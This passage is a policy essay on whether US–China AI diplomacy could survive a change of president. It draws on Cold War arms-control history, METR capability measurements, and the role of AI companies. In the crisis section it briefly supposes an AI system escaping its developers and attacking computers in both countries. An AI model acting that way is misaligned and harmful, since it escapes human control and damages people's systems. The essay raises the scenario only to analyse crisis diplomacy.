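These factors are rough because METR can no longer measure the best models well. In May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current test tasks. It has few tasks that long, and when a model succeeds on nearly all of them, the test gives only a minimum for the model's horizon and can't show whether the trend is continuing. The factors also depend on the period used to calculate the doubling time. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024, which would make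 the factor for 301 days about ten. METR's tasks are mostly in computing and have clear criteria for success, so progress on them may overstate progress on work that is harder to judge.

The factors also do not measure harm. A model that can work five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous. AI would improve even if the talks continued, since nothing the two governments have agreed obliges a company to slow down. During a pause, the governments would lose time for work such as deciding which incidents require a warning or comparing ways to test a model before its release. That loss could be small for months and then suddenly become serious if an AI system from one country caused an accident in the other before anyone had decided whom to call.

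Some of this work will go out of date even without a pause. Between the Shenzhen meeting and the 2029 inauguration, the horizon would grow about 90-fold at the faster rate and 16-fold at the slower one. By the inauguration, a list of dangerous incidents that officials write in early 2027 may omit the most important ones. Committing to revise the list twice a year would therefore probably help more than preventing a four-month pause in 2029, although a pause would also stop the revisions.

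### How AI talks differ from arms talks

Bush inherited about 400 pages of draft treaty from Reagan, and a new president in 2029 may inherit only a few paragraphs on AI. A reset would lose less, since officials could rewrite those paragraphs in days, but the talks would also be easier to drop. Carter had to justify departing from the Vladivostok outline to an angry Brezhnev, whereas a president who wants to avoid AI talks with China can simply not schedule the next meeting. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the September 2026 announcement promised an exchange by that November. If the two governments agree to only one meeting at a time, a new president will have no further meetings to cancel.

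The talks also depend on Xi and Trump personally. In Shenzhen, Xi called diplomacy between the heads of state irreplaceable, according to 24 Chasa. The two met three times in 2026 and may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their diplomacy has worked well so far, but Trump leaves office in 2029, and Xi will have to start again with a successor he may hardly know.

Nixon and Kissinger showed in 1971 how personal diplomacy can leave an agreement unclear. They hid the talks with Dobrynin from Rogers, Smith and the secretary of defence until the day before the announcement. Kissinger wanted Kosygin's letter to state that the two sides would conclude the ABM and offensive agreements "simultaneously". Dobrynin said that the letter already implied this and that going back to the Politburo would cause delay, and Kissinger accepted his assurance. Within days the Soviet delegation in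 Vienna insisted on negotiating the whole ABM agreement first, and no American at the table had taken part in the private talks.

Kissinger could raise the matter with Dobrynin again because Nixon was still president. If two leaders reach an unwritten understanding on AI and one leaves office, the new leader's officials will have to rely on the other side's account of it, or on the memories of the people they have just replaced. The agreement that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached on human involvement in military decisions already has this weakness.

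A third difference is that companies build the most capable AI systems. The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and knew what they had tested. To warn China about a dangerous American model, the US government must first learn of the danger from a company. Company leaders may also change at any time, regardless of elections. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits but resigned before the leaders met in Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported.

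Private ownership also gives some protection against a pause in diplomacy, because company safety teams stay in place when a president leaves. Either government can require its own companies to test models and report accidents without the other's agreement, whereas neither superpower was likely to limit its missiles unless the other did. A break in the talks would do less damage if both countries had sound rules at home.

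### What could shorten a pause

A crisis might push a reluctant new government to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up their hotline, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which urgent messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. In 2026 Trump and Xi announced their incident channel within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face. A president who takes office in 2029 and faces an AI accident in February may not have time for a ten-month review.

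But just as many crises stopped arms control talks. The invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented SALT from opening, and the invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's remaining chances in the Senate. The effect of a crisis seems to depend on whether both governments fear the same thing or one blames the other. An AI system that escaped its developers and attacked computers in both countries would be a shared problem. If an American system shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might suspect an attack, and an untested American government with no working channel would have trouble persuading it otherwise. Counting on a crisis to restart talks would be unwise, especially since the talks are meant to prevent one.

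Permanent technical staff are a safer source of continuity. In 1981 Reagan's government delayed the Standing Consultative Commission, which dealt with existing agreements, by 63 days, but took 525 days to open START. The comparison is not quite fair because the commission did easier work, but it also had a legal basis, regular members and a meeting already on the calendar. The two governments later set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, whose staff exchange routine notices about missiles and kept working through the pause of 1989.

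The United States and China could develop something similar for AI, based on the testing methods that Bessent wants them to exchange. He said their dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Specialists could keep comparing tests while a new president decided larger questions. They would need the president's permission, and Haig's treatment of the commission shows that they might not get it.

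### Which arrangements outlast leaders

| Arrangement | Example | How a new leader can end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning line | Hotline, 1963 | Stop using it | Survived every change of leader to 1991 |
| Ratified treaty | ABM Treaty, 1972; INF Treaty, 1987 | Give six months' notice | Each lasted about 30 years before a president left it |
| Executive agreement | SALT I limits on missiles, 1972 | Let it expire or withdraw | Outlived Nixon and Ford; both sides observed it after it expired |
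| Political commitment | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Announce withdrawal | Trump left in 2018 |
| Agreed outline or joint draft | Vladivostok, 1974; START draft, 1988 | Propose something else | Carter departed from the first; Bush kept most of the second |
| Informal dialogue | Geneva AI talks, 2024 | Set no further date | Lapsed |

The hotline is the best precedent for the AI incident channel. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev set it up, and within sixteen months of the agreement Kennedy had been assassinated and the party had removed Khrushchev, but their successors kept it. It was a teleprinter link that operators at each end tested around the clock, so it did not depend on anyone's friendship. Keeping it also required little of a new leader, who could oppose every arms treaty and still want a way to prevent an accidental war. In 1971 the Soviets were willing to sign an improved version separately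 from SALT, while the Americans at first wanted to hold it back for the final package. The two sides signed it separately that September, before SALT I. Making the AI channel part of a larger bargain over chips or tariffs would put the channel at risk if that bargain failed.

Even if a communication line survives a change of leadership, calls on it may go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary. The same could happen with an AI channel when tensions are high, whoever is in power.

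Among agreements that impose real limits, treaties have lasted longest. The ABM Treaty survived five changes of president, including Reagan's arrival, until George W. Bush withdrew in 2002. The INF Treaty survived four, until Trump withdrew in 2019. Treaty law delayed neither withdrawal by more than six months, but for decades the need to give notice and justify leaving discouraged earlier presidents from withdrawing. A treaty on AI would be hard to get through the Senate, and its terms might be obsolete before the vote.

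Agreements made on a president's authority alone are easier to reach and easier to abandon. During the negotiations with Iran, Secretary of State John Kerry doubted that a future president would "turn around and just nullify" the deal. *The Next President Can Torch Obama's Iran Deal*, from CSBA, a defence research group in Washington, replied that new governments usually review controversial agreements and had annulled a landmark one at least three times recently. Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in May 2018, less than three years after it was concluded.

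An executive agreement can nevertheless last if both sides still want what it does. Kissinger's 1971 draft set a five-year term for the limits on offensive weapons. Dobrynin asked whether it would be better to include a right to withdraw for reasons of supreme national interest, as in the nuclear test ban treaty. The final agreement kept the five-year term for the offensive limits, while the ABM Treaty was of unlimited duration. When the five years ran out in October 1977, the two governments kept observing the limits because they were still negotiating SALT II. An expiry date can also push a new president to act quickly, as New START's did with Biden, though a president who dislikes the agreement can simply let it expire.

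Joint drafts have a mixed record of surviving a change of president. Bush kept more of his predecessor's work than Carter did, probably in part because they shared a party and so much of the text was already finished. A few pages of agreed definitions for AI incidents would carry less weight, but they would save the next delegation from arguing over what the last one had meant.

### Protecting the talks and respecting elections

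Some existing proposals would help the AI dialogue survive a change of leader. Wu Xinbo, quoted in Global Times, urges working teams on both sides to communicate more so that the leaders' understandings are put into practice. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend delegations that mix senior officials with technical experts, which would also leave more people who know the subject after an election. Xinhua reported that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. If the plan covers AI, it could assign tasks to named offices so that the dialogue no longer depends on the next summit.

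The history of arms control suggests some additions that would take little effort. Before the 2028 election, the two governments could agree on a technical meeting for February 2029. The new president could postpone it, as Bush did in 1989, but would have to do so openly and would face pressure to name another date. The two governments could also write down every understanding in both languages, including those reached by the leaders alone. They could move the incident channel from the Treasury to an office with permanent staff, so it would not have to wait for the Senate to confirm a new secretary. During the transition, the outgoing government could brief its successor on how the channel works. Unlike the summit that Johnson proposed to Nixon, this briefing would not commit anyone to a policy.

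There is a good democratic case against protecting much more than this. Reagan called SALT II fatally flawed, won the election and was entitled to act on that view. The next president would have even less obligation to keep a private understanding between Trump and Xi, made without a vote in Congress, than Reagan had to keep SALT II. The understanding might also be a bad one. Governments know little about what AI will be able to do in 2029, so a rule that stays in force after the leaders who made it leave office could keep a mistake in place.

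Voters do not choose a president on one issue, however. AP found that high prices, the Iran war and concerns about corruption drove the 2026 vote, and a similar mix of issues will probably drive the 2028 vote. The winner will have a mandate to review the AI talks, but can hardly claim that voters wanted to go a year without a warning line. The more an agreement limits what the United States may build, the stronger the case for seeking the Senate's approval first and letting a later president withdraw with six months' notice. Answering a call about an accident does not limit either country's freedom to develop AI, so the governments could reasonably make that part of their agreement hard to interrupt.
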